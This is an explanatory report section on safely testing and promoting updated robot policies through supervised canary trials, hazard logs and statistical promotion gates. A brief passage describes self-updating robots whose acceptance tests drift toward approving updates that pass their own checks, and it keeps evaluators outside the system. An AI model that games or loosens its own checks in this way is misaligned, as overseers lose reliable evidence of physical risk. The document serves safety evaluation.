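The evidence reviewed includes each robot's own calibration of the camera, tool and force sensor. Engineers can't copy these values between robots, even of the same model. If one robot's camera points 1 degree further left than another's, using the other robot's calibration would misplace an object 60 cm away by about 1 cm.

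Two components that each work correctly can still produce a wrong movement if they don't match. Suppose the incumbent's network outputs numbers between −1 and 1, and the controller multiplies them by 20 mm to get the next step. The engineers trained the candidate for steps of at most 5 mm, but someone installs the new weights without changing the multiplier.

The gripper is 4 mm to the right of the cup. The candidate outputs −0.8, which should move the gripper 4 mm left but moves it 16 mm, so it ends up 12 mm too far left. The candidate then outputs a full step to the right, which moves the gripper 20 mm instead of 5 and leaves it 8 mm too far right. The gripper keeps swinging 20 mm left and 20 mm right without settling over the cup. At five steps a second, its average speed is 0.1 m/s, so a speed cap of 0.15 m/s might never take effect.

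*Physical AI* proposes trying the new release on a few supervised robots while others keep working with the previous one, so the team can compare the two at the same time. The team sets its criteria beforehand, including contact loads, temperature, interventions and recovery time. It reports each hardware configuration separately because a better average across the fleet can hide a fault that affects one version of the gripper.

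Rollback has to cover the whole configuration too. If the candidate needed new motor firmware, reloading the incumbent's weights restores only part of the old system. The team in the example reinstalls the complete previous configuration, checks the calibration and runs a physical acceptance test before the robot returns to work. Some firmware can't be downgraded, so the team needs a tested recovery procedure before it installs the update. For the canteen arm, the best evidence that rollback works is a real switch back to the incumbent, followed by a few slow placements.

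### ICAN-Deploy and the constant identity

A manifest changes whenever the team replaces the weights. Qin and colleagues designed their canary system, ICAN-Deploy, to keep a robot's identity constant through such updates. The identity is a hash, a code that changes when the data used to compute it changes, like the checksum on the safety settings.

Ordinary deployment tools calculate the hash from the running software, so every canary produces a new hash. If a safety certificate refers to the hash, each canary could require a new certificate. Qin and colleagues estimate that a fleet of a million robots with weekly updates would have a million identity changes a week, all of which certifiers, insurers and regulators would have to track.

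ICAN-Deploy's hash covers the names of a robot's capabilities, such as "grasp" and "place", along with items such as the robot's rule files and the instructions for its language model. It leaves out the capabilities' version numbers, so updating grasp from 1.0.0 to 1.1.0 does not change the hash.

The update passes through these states:

1. The job waits as *pending*, then enters *validating*, where software checks the version and its contract, the declared terms for using the capability.
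2. In *shadow running*, the system replays the new version without letting it act. A clean replay leads to *shadow passed*.
3. In *canary running*, the new version is provisionally active while the system counts events such as attempted unsafe actions.
4. If the counts are acceptable, the job moves to *canary promoted*. The system then makes the new version the active one in a single step, and the job becomes *promoted*.
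5. If the counts are too high or the program crashes, the job ends as *rolled back* and the old version stays active.

Qin and colleagues ran 100 of these cycles with a simulated Franka arm, each with a 30-second canary and five grasp commands. The hash was the same at all 400 recorded transitions. When they included the version numbers in the hash, every cycle produced three different hashes. They also caused 50 crashes during canaries, and the system restored the old version each time. This is good evidence that the software keeps consistent records and recovers from crashes, but the experiment did not test whether a new way of grasping was safe.

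### Does the certificate carry over?

Qin and colleagues claim that a system certified once can ship "arbitrary capability evolution under that same certification", as long as only versions change and the names stay the same. Suppose the canteen arm's grasp 1.0.0 squeezes a cup with 6 N and its grasp 1.1.0 with 20 N, enough to buckle the weakest cup. Both versions have the same name and hash. If the certifier relied on tests of the gentler version, the certificate would now cover an untested 20 N grasp.

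Qin and colleagues accept this point in their discussion. They write that "identity invariance is not behavioural invariance", and give the example of a later grasp with a more aggressive torque profile, which the hash would not reveal. They rely on the validator and the contracts to catch such changes. The certificate can therefore carry over only if those checks cover every property the certifier relied on, which is difficult to achieve for a learned policy. A contract can set a maximum grip force, but writing one that covers every way of approaching a cup is much harder.

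They also raise the objection that their result is a tautology, because the hash stays constant only by leaving out the part that changes. They reply that the comparison version lost this property after a small code change, so the property does constrain the software. That answers the objection, but a constant hash still isn't evidence of constant behaviour.

They recommend the design where an audit trail, certificate or regulatory filing depends on a stable identity, and the ordinary approach elsewhere. This scope is narrower than the claim about certification suggests.

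The hash is poorly suited to a hardware canary because it changes when someone edits a rule file but not when someone replaces the network that moves the arm. Two of the system's defaults are also unsuitable. The system promotes a new version even if it received no commands during the canary, although a trial with no attempts provides no evidence. To avoid false alarms while the operator is briefly away, it also ignores events that still await a person's ruling, which may be the most important events in the file from a physical trial.

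A team can use two codes. One identifies the robot and stays constant, so its records remain linked. The other is a hash of the full release manifest, and the canary result refers only to that hash.

### How the results enter a risk assessment

Yang and colleagues summarise the risk assessment procedure from ISO 12100, the general standard for machinery. A team describes the robot's intended use and foreseeable misuse, identifies the hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, and reduces them. It then records the remaining risk and who accepted it. The team does much of this work before the canary, because the speed and force limits depend on it. It then uses the canary results to confirm or correct its assumptions.

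Yang and colleagues recommend a hazard log with a row for each intolerable hazard. A row includes the cause, the people or property at risk, the protection, the test of that protection, the responsible person and the changes that would reopen the question. Part of a log for the canteen arm might look like this:

| Hazard | Main protection | What the canary adds | Does the protection rely on the policy? |
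|---|---|---|---|
| The arm traps a hand against the tray | Safety-rated speed limit and a limit on the arm's force | Speed and force readings from ten attempts | No |
| The arm hits someone who crosses the line | Safety-rated speed limit and emergency stop | The measured stopping distance | No |
| The arm tips hot coffee over someone | The policy keeps the cup upright | Ten placements with cold water | Yes |

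In this log, two of the three hazards have a protection that works whatever the policy does. Yang and colleagues suggest calculating this share, but they warn that it does not measure the remaining risk. It helps show which evidence a new policy puts in doubt. After retraining, the measurements of the speed limit mostly still apply, but testers have to collect the evidence about hot coffee again.

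A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, as a tree with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the ends of the branches. The canteen team's main claim could be only that the candidate is safe enough for 200 supervised attempts at up to 0.25 m/s, with plastic cups of cold water and nobody inside the line.

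Ten attempts can support parts of that argument, such as the claims that the limits held, the stop worked and no gross fault appeared. But they leave the upper bound on the arm's failure rate too high to show that it rarely spills. A small trial is therefore mainly useful for supporting narrow claims.

*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, recommends gathering evidence in stages. Tests on recorded or simulated data come first, followed by hardware trials with inert materials and cautious limits. Supervised procedures come next, with stopping conditions registered in advance and enough repetitions to reveal the ordinary failures. The team then deliberately introduces faults, such as disagreeing sensors or poor calibration. Longer unattended operation or a wider range of devices would come only after these stages.

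The ten placements with cold water are part of the hardware trials with inert materials. Passing them is a reason to run more supervised attempts, but the team still has to find out what the arm does when a camera fails halfway to the tray.

Yang and colleagues note that two widely used AI management frameworks, one from the American standards agency NIST and the other ISO/IEC 42001, describe how to manage risk but do not by themselves specify the physical evidence that a particular robot needs. The team has to decide how much evidence is enough and defend that threshold.

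### Who should decide?

Yang and colleagues want exactly one person to be accountable for each decision that affects safety, even if many others do the work. That person records a go, a conditional go or a no-go, and links that decision to the exact configuration and the evidence. If three people share the decision, each may assume that another has checked the emergency stop.

In the canteen, the person responsible for the arm's safe operation should decide whether to widen testing, provided they understand the hazards and have the authority to refuse. The policy's developer should present the results and answer questions because they know the candidate best. But a developer who has spent weeks on the policy has a reason to blame a stop on a nervous operator, and knowing what the policy was meant to do makes it easy to excuse an odd movement.

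Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that when a robot updates itself, its own acceptance test can drift towards approving updates that pass its checks while the physical risk grows. If one learned model both proposes actions and judges their safety, the same mistake can affect both. Zhou and colleagues therefore keep the final evaluator and its criteria outside the system, where the updating process cannot change them. There is a similar risk when one person writes both a policy and its pass mark.

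They distinguish acceptance, which means keeping an update as the starting point for later ones, from release, which is permission to operate physically under stated conditions. The developer can reasonably decide to continue training from the candidate's weights, but letting the candidate move the arm faster is a release decision that someone else needs to make.

*EndoRSI* separated the two roles only partly, because the investigators who authorised each run had also suggested the "align, then advance" approach. In a small laboratory, a colleague who has not worked on the candidate can review it. Going through the logs and video from ten attempts should take about an hour.

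Yang and colleagues' update procedure includes a canary release, with thresholds set beforehand for promotion and automatic rollback. Automatic rollback makes sense when the existing policy is known to be safe and can take over from the arm's current state. Promotion increases exposure to a new policy, so a person should confirm it.

### An invented review of the cup-placing canary

The following review and its measurements are invented. The canteen arm normally moves at up to 1 m/s. For the canary, the team slows the whole motion to one eighth of its normal speed, for a planned top speed of 0.125 m/s, and sets the speed limiter at 0.15 m/s. The gripper's force cap is 10 N. The team uses plastic cups of cold water, draws ten cup positions in advance and plans to end the trial at the second emergency stop.

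| Item in the file | Finding |
|---|---|
| Configuration | All items match the manifest, and the safety checksum did not change |
| Attempts | Ten started; nine cups placed upright within 30 seconds |
| Interventions | One emergency stop, in attempt 7, as the arm swung towards the edge of the tray |
| Contact and damage | None |
| Highest measured speed | 0.15 m/s |
| Highest gripper force | 7.8 N |
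| Limiter | Shortened 46 of 1,150 commands |
| Starting positions | Eight across the front and middle of the table, two in the back left corner |
| Return to the incumbent | Reloaded and tested with three slow placements, all successful |

The developer argues for wider testing because the arm succeeded nine times, nothing broke, and the limiter changed only 4 per cent of the commands. The kitchen's safety lead, who makes the final decision, asks for the limiter's record for each attempt.

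| Attempts | Cup position | Commands | Shortened by the limiter | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Back left | 120 | 30 | Success |
| 7 | Back left | 70 | 14 | Emergency stop |
| The other eight | Front and middle | 960 | 2 | Eight successes |

Almost all the limiter's activity came from attempts 3 and 7, the two in the back left corner. Attempt 3 succeeded, but it therefore looks much like attempt 7, which failed. In both, the first command the limiter shortened was for 0.25 m/s, twice the planned top speed. At full speed, the same command would be for 2 m/s, and the arm would carry four times the kinetic energy it has at its normal top speed.

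During the return test, the incumbent placed cups from both back left positions without triggering the limiter, so the slow speed and the positions are unlikely to be the cause. With the motors off, the engineers run the candidate on the recorded images and find that its requests jump when the rim of the tray hides part of the cup.

The safety lead has four options:

- **Widen.** Broader testing would put more cups in the corner where both attempts went wrong. Limiting it to the front and middle would be safer, but the kitchen needs the whole table.
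- **Repeat.** Another ten attempts would make sense if the stop looked like a false alarm or a sensor had failed. Here the team has a likely cause, and repeating the trial would expose the arm to the same fault.
- **Revise.** The developer can add demonstrations with partly hidden cups, then submit the result as a new candidate.
- **Reject.** This would suit a candidate with large requests all over the table, or one whose fault nobody could explain.

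She chooses to revise. The new candidate will start again from zero, with the same limits and four of its ten cups in the back left corner. She also asks that the first page of the next file list the limiter's count for each attempt, because the problem did not show in the overall figure of 4 per cent.

### Which later changes void a pass?

Suppose the revised candidate passes and the safety lead approves wider testing. Yang and colleagues do not discard evidence after every change. They ask which claims the change affects and whether the assumptions behind the evidence still hold. For the canteen arm, the approval could include a list like this:

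| Later change | Effect on the canary result |
|---|---|
| New weights, or a new instruction to the policy | Void; the policy is a new candidate |
| New action scaling, preprocessing or controller gains | Void, even with the same weights |
| A moved camera or new camera firmware | Suspended until the team checks calibration and delay and repeats some attempts |
| New gripper pads | Suspended until the team checks the grip and its force |
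| Glass cups, hot drinks or another table | Does not cover the new conditions |
| A different emergency stop or a new supervision procedure | Suspended until the team tests the new arrangement |
| A collision, or a near miss that nobody can explain | Suspended until the team finds the cause |

A change can matter even if the success rate stays the same. In a hypothetical case from Yang and colleagues, new camera firmware leaves a robot's success rate at 96 per cent, but its slowest control cycles lengthen from 72 to 128 milliseconds, past the 100-millisecond deadline. In the extra 56 milliseconds, the canteen arm would move less than 1 cm at the canary's speed limit but almost 6 cm at full speed.

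Evidence can also go out of date without anyone changing the robot. In another of their examples, a mobile robot initially needs to be 1.90 m from an approaching person. Then its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds, its braking weakens from 2 to 1.2 metres per second squared, and its estimates of position become 10 cm less certain, so it needs 2.86 m. A person 2 m away would seem safe by the original figure but would be almost a metre too close. The canteen team can guard against this by repeating its stopping test with a ruler at the start of each testing day, and suspending the approval if the arm travels further than it did in the canary.

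## How does a canary guard against promoting a policy too soon?

Suppose the canteen's developer revises the rejected candidate five times without removing the fault, so every version still does something hazardous in 10 per cent of its attempts. Each version has a 35 per cent chance of completing a ten-attempt canary without a hazard. The chance that the fault shows up in all five canaries is 0.65 to the fifth power, or 12 per cent. There is therefore an 88 per cent chance that at least one version passes, even though it is no safer than the one the team rejected.

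This can happen without anyone cheating. Each revision is a new candidate, so it is reasonable to test it from scratch, and a reviewer who opens only the last file will find ten clean attempts.

A team that expects to test up to five versions can require more attempts from each. With 24 attempts, a version with a 10 per cent hazard rate passes 8 per cent of the time, and the chance of at least one pass among five such versions falls to about 34 per cent. This calculation is pessimistic because it assumes that no revision helps. If the developer has found the cause, as with the hidden cups in the back left corner, a few extra attempts with cups in that corner test the repair better than 14 more attempts spread across the table.

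### Choosing the best of many scores

A team can also mislead itself by testing many versions and keeping the one with the highest score. Selection bias usually makes that score too high, because the top version tends to have been lucky as well as good.

Yu measured it in AgenticRobotics, a system in which a language model, without supervision, manages the training, testing and promotion of robot policies. All the evidence comes from simulated robots and artificial data.

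In one campaign, the system tried to raise the success rate of SmolVLA above 70 per cent on ten simulated tasks. It started from a version with a reported rate of 55 per cent and tested each new version in 100 attempts. In round 2, a version made by combining the weights of several networks scored 63 per cent, and the system recorded it as the champion. Later versions scored between 47 and 55 per cent, and none replaced it. When Yu tested the champion again, it succeeded in 56.5 per cent of 1,200 attempts.

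The inflated record was also harder for a better policy to beat. A version with a true success rate of 60 per cent would have been an improvement, but would have scored above 63 per cent in only about a quarter of 100-attempt tests.

Yu calculates that the best of 27 such scores is 9.8 percentage points too high on average. At these success rates, chance typically shifts a score based on 100 attempts by about 5 points, and the highest of 27 scores tends to be about twice that far above the true rate. Requiring a 12-point gain before promotion, instead of the original 8, cut the overestimate to 5.2 points.

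Another pair of policies had scored 48 and 53 per cent. Over 200 new attempts each, both succeeded 46 per cent of the time.

A success rate measured over ten attempts is much noisier than one measured over 100. If five candidates all have a true success rate of 70 per cent, the chance that at least one places nine or more cups in ten attempts is about 55 per cent. The team can choose that candidate, but it needs fresh attempts to estimate how good the candidate is.

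### Changing the rules after seeing the results

Suppose the canteen team sets a threshold of nine successes out of ten, gets eight, and decides that is close enough. A policy with a true success rate of 60 per cent has a 5 per cent chance of at least nine successes and a 17 per cent chance of at least eight, so lowering the threshold more than triples the chance of passing a mediocre policy.

Scoring can cause a similar error. If a cup leans against the rim of the tray, someone has to decide whether it counts as upright, and a developer who knows which policy placed it may favor the new one. One such decision in every ten attempts adds 10 percentage points to the new policy's success rate.

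Retries also raise the score, as they did when Xiao and colleagues allowed eight per attempt. *Physical AI* recommends separately recording first-try successes, successes after a retry and successes with human help. An arm that needs two tries to put down a cup may still be useful, but the team shouldn't compare its score with the incumbent's first-try score.

### Checking the results as they arrive

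An ordinary statistical test assumes that the team fixes the number of attempts beforehand and runs the test once. If the team tests after every few attempts and stops as soon as the result looks good, which is called optional stopping, a false success becomes more likely. Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* that adding attempts after an inconclusive test and then testing again has the same effect.

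To measure the effect of repeated checks, Yu generated 200,000 artificial comparisons between two equally good policies, with a check after every 100 attempts, up to a maximum of 1,200. Each check used McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs of attempts in which one policy succeeded and the other failed. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, about 5 per cent of comparisons should end in a false promotion, but with repeated checks 16.1 per cent did.

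Anytime-valid tests are designed for repeated checking. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, describe one called N-SCORE. A simplified version for the canteen arm works like this:

1. Before the trial, the team chooses the highest acceptable chance of wrongly declaring the candidate better, say 5 per cent, and a maximum number of attempts. The evidence score starts at 1.
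2. The candidate and the incumbent each make one attempt from the same cup position.
3. If only the candidate succeeds, the team multiplies the score by 1.5. If only the incumbent succeeds, it multiplies the score by 0.5. If both succeed or both fail, the score stays the same.
4. If the score reaches 20, which is 1 divided by 0.05, the team stops and concludes that the candidate is better. Otherwise it runs another pair, up to the maximum.

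In symbols, each pair changes the score *X* as follows:

new *X* = *X* × (1 + ξ × (*r*₁ − *r*₀))

Here, *r*₁ is the candidate's result and *r*₀ is the incumbent's, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. The parameter ξ sets how much the team stakes on each pair, and the example uses 0.5.

If the policies are equally good, each is equally likely to win a pair, and the average of 1.5 and 0.5 is 1, so the score does not grow on average. Ville's inequality then guarantees that a score starting at 1 has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the team checks it. If the candidate is worse than the incumbent, the score tends to shrink, and its chance of reaching 20 is no higher.

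A larger ξ makes the score grow faster after a win but fall further after a loss. At ξ = 1, a single loss reduces the score to zero permanently. N-SCORE adjusts ξ during the trial using only earlier pairs, because choosing ξ after seeing the result would make the bet unfair.

Yu compared several rules on artificial data. He also simulated candidates that were 8 points better than the incumbent to measure how many real improvements each rule detected.

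| Rule | False promotions between equal policies | Real 8-point gains detected | Average attempts before a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar's test, checked repeatedly | 16.1% | not reported | not reported |
| Gain of at least 12 points, checked once | 4.9% | 31% | 100 |
| E-process, a test like the one above | 0.3% | 61% | 920 |
| Mixture test, which allows for many possible sizes of gain | 0.7% | 86% | 700 |

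The two anytime-valid tests, in the last two rows, kept false promotions below 1 per cent. They also detected more of the real gains, but partly because they used seven to nine times as many attempts as the single check.

### Why the two policies have to be tested in pairs

The bet is fair only if two equally good policies have the same chance of winning each pair. If the incumbent makes all its attempts in the morning and the candidate makes all its attempts in the afternoon, when the light is better, the candidate will win more pairs even if it is no better. The score will keep growing, so extra attempts will make the team more confident in the wrong answer.

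When Yu simulated disturbances that affected both policies equally, the anytime-valid rules kept false promotions at about 0.3 per cent. When the disturbances affected each policy separately, false promotions rose to between 11.8 and 50.5 per cent for the tests that update after every attempt, including the e-process. Yu concludes that the guarantee depends on paired evaluation and should not be relied on for unpaired comparisons.

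On the canteen arm, pairing means putting the cup on the same tape mark for both policies and running one straight after the other. A coin toss can decide which goes first, so that neither always gets the warmer motors. Matching the starting conditions doesn't guarantee the same result. When Yu repeated 100 simulated attempts from identical starting states, the total number of successes was the same, but 22 attempts changed from success to failure or the reverse.

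### Blind, randomised evaluation

A Toyota Research Institute team used a stricter version of this procedure on nine hardware stations in a study with nearly 2,000 real attempts. Abuelsamen reports that the team grouped the attempts by starting condition and shuffled the order of the policies within each group. The evaluations were also blind, so knowing which policy was running couldn't influence the score.

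*Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024), a guide to evaluating robot policies, recommends similar precautions. According to Abuelsamen's summary, it advises teams to write the success criteria before the run, have someone other than the criteria's author score the attempts, overlay camera images to match starting positions, and mix the policies blindly within one session.

Blinding the person at the stop button is harder to justify in a first canary, because an operator who knows that the candidate has never moved the arm may watch more closely and react sooner. The team can instead blind the scoring by having a colleague judge the videos later, in shuffled order and without the policies' names. Judging ten 30-second attempts takes a few minutes. In broader testing, software can hide the policy's name from the operator too, provided the operator treats every attempt as if the candidate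 were in control.

### How many attempts does a comparison need?

Comparing two policies takes more attempts than estimating one policy's success rate, because chance affects both results. For true success rates of 60 and 70 per cent, *Physical AI* puts the requirement at about 356 independent attempts per policy, which gives an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference with the usual 5 per cent threshold. On the canteen arm, the total of 712 attempts would take about 36 hours.

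Detecting a larger gap takes far fewer matched pairs. Abuelsamen calculates that 57 are enough for a gap of 20 points, and the canteen team could run that many in just under six hours. His figure assumes that the two policies get different results in 30 per cent of pairs, a value he did not find in the literature. If the results differed in half the pairs, the same formula gives 96.

An example in *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* shows how much the number of attempts matters. On a pancake task, policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 attempts (83%) and policy B in 11 of 17 (65%). Despite this gap, the results were compatible with no difference between the policies. With ten times as many attempts and the same percentages, a difference of zero was no longer plausible.

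Ten attempts per policy can reveal only large differences between policies. By default, AgenticRobotics promotes a policy outright only if its gain is at least 1.5 times the statistical margin of error. A candidate that placed all ten cups would qualify only if the incumbent placed five or fewer.

Sequential tests reduce the number of attempts by stopping early when the difference between two policies is clear. A team using STEP, a method from a 2025 paper by Snyder and colleagues, first sets the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of attempts. STEP then calculates whether the team should stop or continue for each possible pair of success counts at each stage. If the evidence is still weak at the maximum, the test ends without a winner. Snyder and colleagues report that STEP needs up to 32 per cent fewer attempts than earlier sequential methods, with the largest reductions in the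 hardest comparisons.

STEP accepts only success or failure as a result, while N-SCORE can also use partial credit. A team could give the canteen arm one sixth of a point each for reaching the cup, gripping it, lifting it, carrying it, setting it down and letting go. An arm that never moves would then score 0, and one that drops the cup just above the tray would score 4/6, although both failed the task.

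Snyder and colleagues applied both methods to recorded results from the Toyota study, which compared two policies on five long tasks, with 50 real attempts per policy on each task. The table shows how many attempts per policy each test needed to identify the better one.

| Task | STEP, success or failure | N-SCORE, partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Set up breakfast | 15 | 12 |
| Clear a counter | 23 | 16 |
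| Cut an apple | undecided after 50 | 29 |
| Clean up litter | undecided after 50 | 36 |
| Fit a bicycle rotor | undecided after 50 | undecided after 50 |
| Total attempts, both policies | 376 of 500 | 286 of 500 |

Partial credit with N-SCORE therefore saved about 43 per cent of the hardware attempts. The 70 per cent saving that Snyder and colleagues highlight comes from simulated attempts. Both savings are measured against a fixed plan of 50 real or 200 simulated attempts per policy and task, so they depend on how large that plan was. The method also assumes that attempts are independent and come from the same range of conditions, which is hard to achieve when testing one arm in one afternoon.

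Partial credit helps compare abilities but measures harm poorly. An arm that carries hot coffee almost to the tray and then drops it earns more credit than one that stays still, so harmful events need a separate count.

### Comparing several candidates at once

A full ranking of five candidates and an incumbent requires comparing 15 pairs of policies. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of a false result, the chance of at least one error in the ranking can be much higher. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 per cent equally among the pairs, allowing 0.33 per cent for each, but this requires more attempts.

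*AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) uses the error allowance more efficiently. Once it has enough evidence to rank one pair of policies, it moves that pair's share of the allowance to the undecided pairs. It also directs new attempts to policies in those pairs, and a team can stop at any time with a partial ranking.

With an overall error limit of 10 per cent, AnyRank needed up to 50 per cent fewer hardware evaluations than Bonferroni to rank four policies using data from RoboArena, a project in which several laboratories test policies on the same type of arm. With seven policies and 5,106 evaluations, AnyRank could not separate the top five. RoboArena's own leaderboard method ranked all seven, but its order changed as the data grew from 2,450 to 5,106 evaluations. For a promotion decision, a five-way tie is more useful than a ranking that may change with more data.

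AnyRank can also use simulated results to decide where to start. Its error limit holds even if the simulations are inaccurate, but accurate ones may save few hardware trials. On a towel-folding task where simulated and real scores had a correlation of 0.89, using the simulated scores reduced the number of hardware trials only from 204 to 195. Like N-SCORE, AnyRank assumes that attempts are independent and come from the same range of conditions.

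### Combining simulated and real attempts

Simulated attempts are cheap, but the simulator may be consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for this with a method called SureSim. The team runs a policy in a small number of set-ups both on the robot and in simulation, and in many more set-ups in simulation only. The paired results supply the correction:

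estimated real success = average of extra simulated attempts + average of (real − simulated) in the pairs

Suppose the canteen candidate succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 extra simulated attempts. In 50 paired set-ups, it succeeds 41 times in simulation (82 per cent) and 35 times on the real arm (70 per cent). The real rate is 12 points lower, so the estimated real success rate is 80 − 12 = 68 per cent.

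The method saves hardware attempts only if the simulator usually succeeds and fails in the same set-ups as the real arm. In the example, the real results alone have a variance of 0.21. If the simulator and the arm disagree in 8 of the 50 pairs, the variance of the differences is about 0.15, so the correction is more precise than the real results. If simulated and real results were unrelated, the variance of the differences would rise to about 0.36, and using the simulator would make the estimate less precise.

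Badithela and colleagues report needing 20 to 25 per cent fewer hardware attempts with two types of policy, and they include a case in which the simulator was too unlike reality to help. The real set-ups must also be a random sample of the conditions the team wants to cover. SureSim estimates the average performance of one policy, so it is better suited to checking whether a candidate reaches a required success rate than to choosing between two candidates.

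### Does a stricter rule choose better policies?

In Yu's own test, it chose worse checkpoints, which are copies of a network saved at different points in training. Yu gave each of eight checkpoints 200 simulated attempts on ten tasks, using five tasks to choose a checkpoint and reserving the other five to measure how good the choice was.

| Rule for choosing | Average success on the reserved tasks | False promotions per run |
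|---|---|---|
| Take the last checkpoint | 60.0% | not applicable |
| Random search | 54.4% | not applicable |
| Take the best observed score | 54.0% | not applicable |
| E-process | 53.9% | 0.067 |
| Gain of at least 8 points | 51.8% | 0.005 |
| Gain of at least 12 points | 50.0% | 0.001 |

The last checkpoint was the best of the eight, and taking it required no testing. The 12-point rule almost never made a false promotion, but the checkpoints it chose had a success rate 10 points lower. A rule that requires a large gain will often keep an early checkpoint when training improves the policy in small steps. The checkpoints that did best on the tasks used for choosing also differed from those that did best on the reserved tasks, so every rule that relied on measured scores did worse than taking the last checkpoint.

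The e-process made about one false promotion in 15 runs, more than either fixed margin did. A run can involve several comparisons, so a 5 per cent limit on the error rate of each does not keep the error rate of the whole run below 5 per cent.

Yu accepts this result but replies that the gate is meant to control error, not to find the best policy. He also notes that the training run improved steadily, which is when taking the last checkpoint works best. If a policy gets worse late in training, as the one for packing soft toys did, taking the last checkpoint would promote the worse version.

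I find no reason in these results to drop the gate from a canary.

The eight checkpoints differed only in how often they succeeded, while a canary mainly has to catch policies that could break something. Still, the results are a good reason not to use a strict gate alone to choose between harmless candidates.

### The cost of waiting

Holding back a good candidate also does harm. Suppose the incumbent drops 5 per cent of cups and the candidate drops 3 per cent. If the canteen serves 500 cups a day, each day of delay means about ten extra dropped cups. By the usual formula, detecting this difference takes about 1,500 attempts per policy, or 150 hours in total. At 30 hours of testing a week, that would take five weeks, and the canteen would drop about 250 extra cups while the team confirmed that the candidate was better.

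A team can reduce this delay by judging harm separately from success rates. It can reload the incumbent if the candidate turns out slightly worse, but it can't undo a burn, so it makes sense to be strict about hazards from the start and settle small differences in success later.

Once the candidate is allowed to handle real orders under supervision, software can randomly assign each cup to one of the two policies. At 500 cups a day, each policy reaches 1,500 attempts in six days. The comparison costs much less because the arm does useful work throughout, although the team still needs an operator and the speed and force limits.

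### Which guards work with ten attempts?

Some guards cost almost nothing and work at any sample size, while others need far more data than a canary provides.

| Guard | Is a ten-attempt canary enough? |
|---|---|
| Write the pass mark, the stopping rule and the definition of success beforehand | Yes |
| Log every candidate, including rejected and unfinished ones | Yes |
| Record first-try successes separately from retries | Yes |
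| Have someone score the videos without knowing the policy | Yes |
| Let a bad result block the candidate, but never let a good one promote it automatically | Yes |
| Show that the candidate beats the incumbent | Only if the gap is huge |
| Rank several similar candidates | No |
| Correct a simulator's success rate | No; the paired sample is too small for a useful estimate |

The log should have a line for each version, with its manifest hash, the date, the number of attempts, the result and the reason for the next revision. A reviewer can then see that a clean canary was the fifth try and ask for more attempts. The team should start each line before the arm moves, so that a trial abandoned after two bad attempts still appears.

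A small trial is suited to vetoing a policy because two early emergency stops can be enough to reject it, while ten clean attempts justify only more supervised ones. Yu warns that passing a statistical gate does not certify a policy as safe and that real robots need independent safety interlocks.

Ten extra attempts with the incumbent, alternating with the candidate's, are still worth the half hour they take, because if both policies start missing the cup, the camera has probably moved. But the scores are weak evidence of which policy is better. When the candidate places nine cups and the incumbent seven, Fisher's exact test gives a 29 per cent probability that the candidate would lead by at least that much if the policies were equally good. Even the quickest hardware decision in the N-SCORE results took 12 attempts per policy.

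The team should compare the candidate with the incumbent during broader testing, using a sequential test and a maximum number of attempts set in advance. The candidate's ten canary attempts should not count towards this comparison, because the candidate reached broader testing only by doing well in them.
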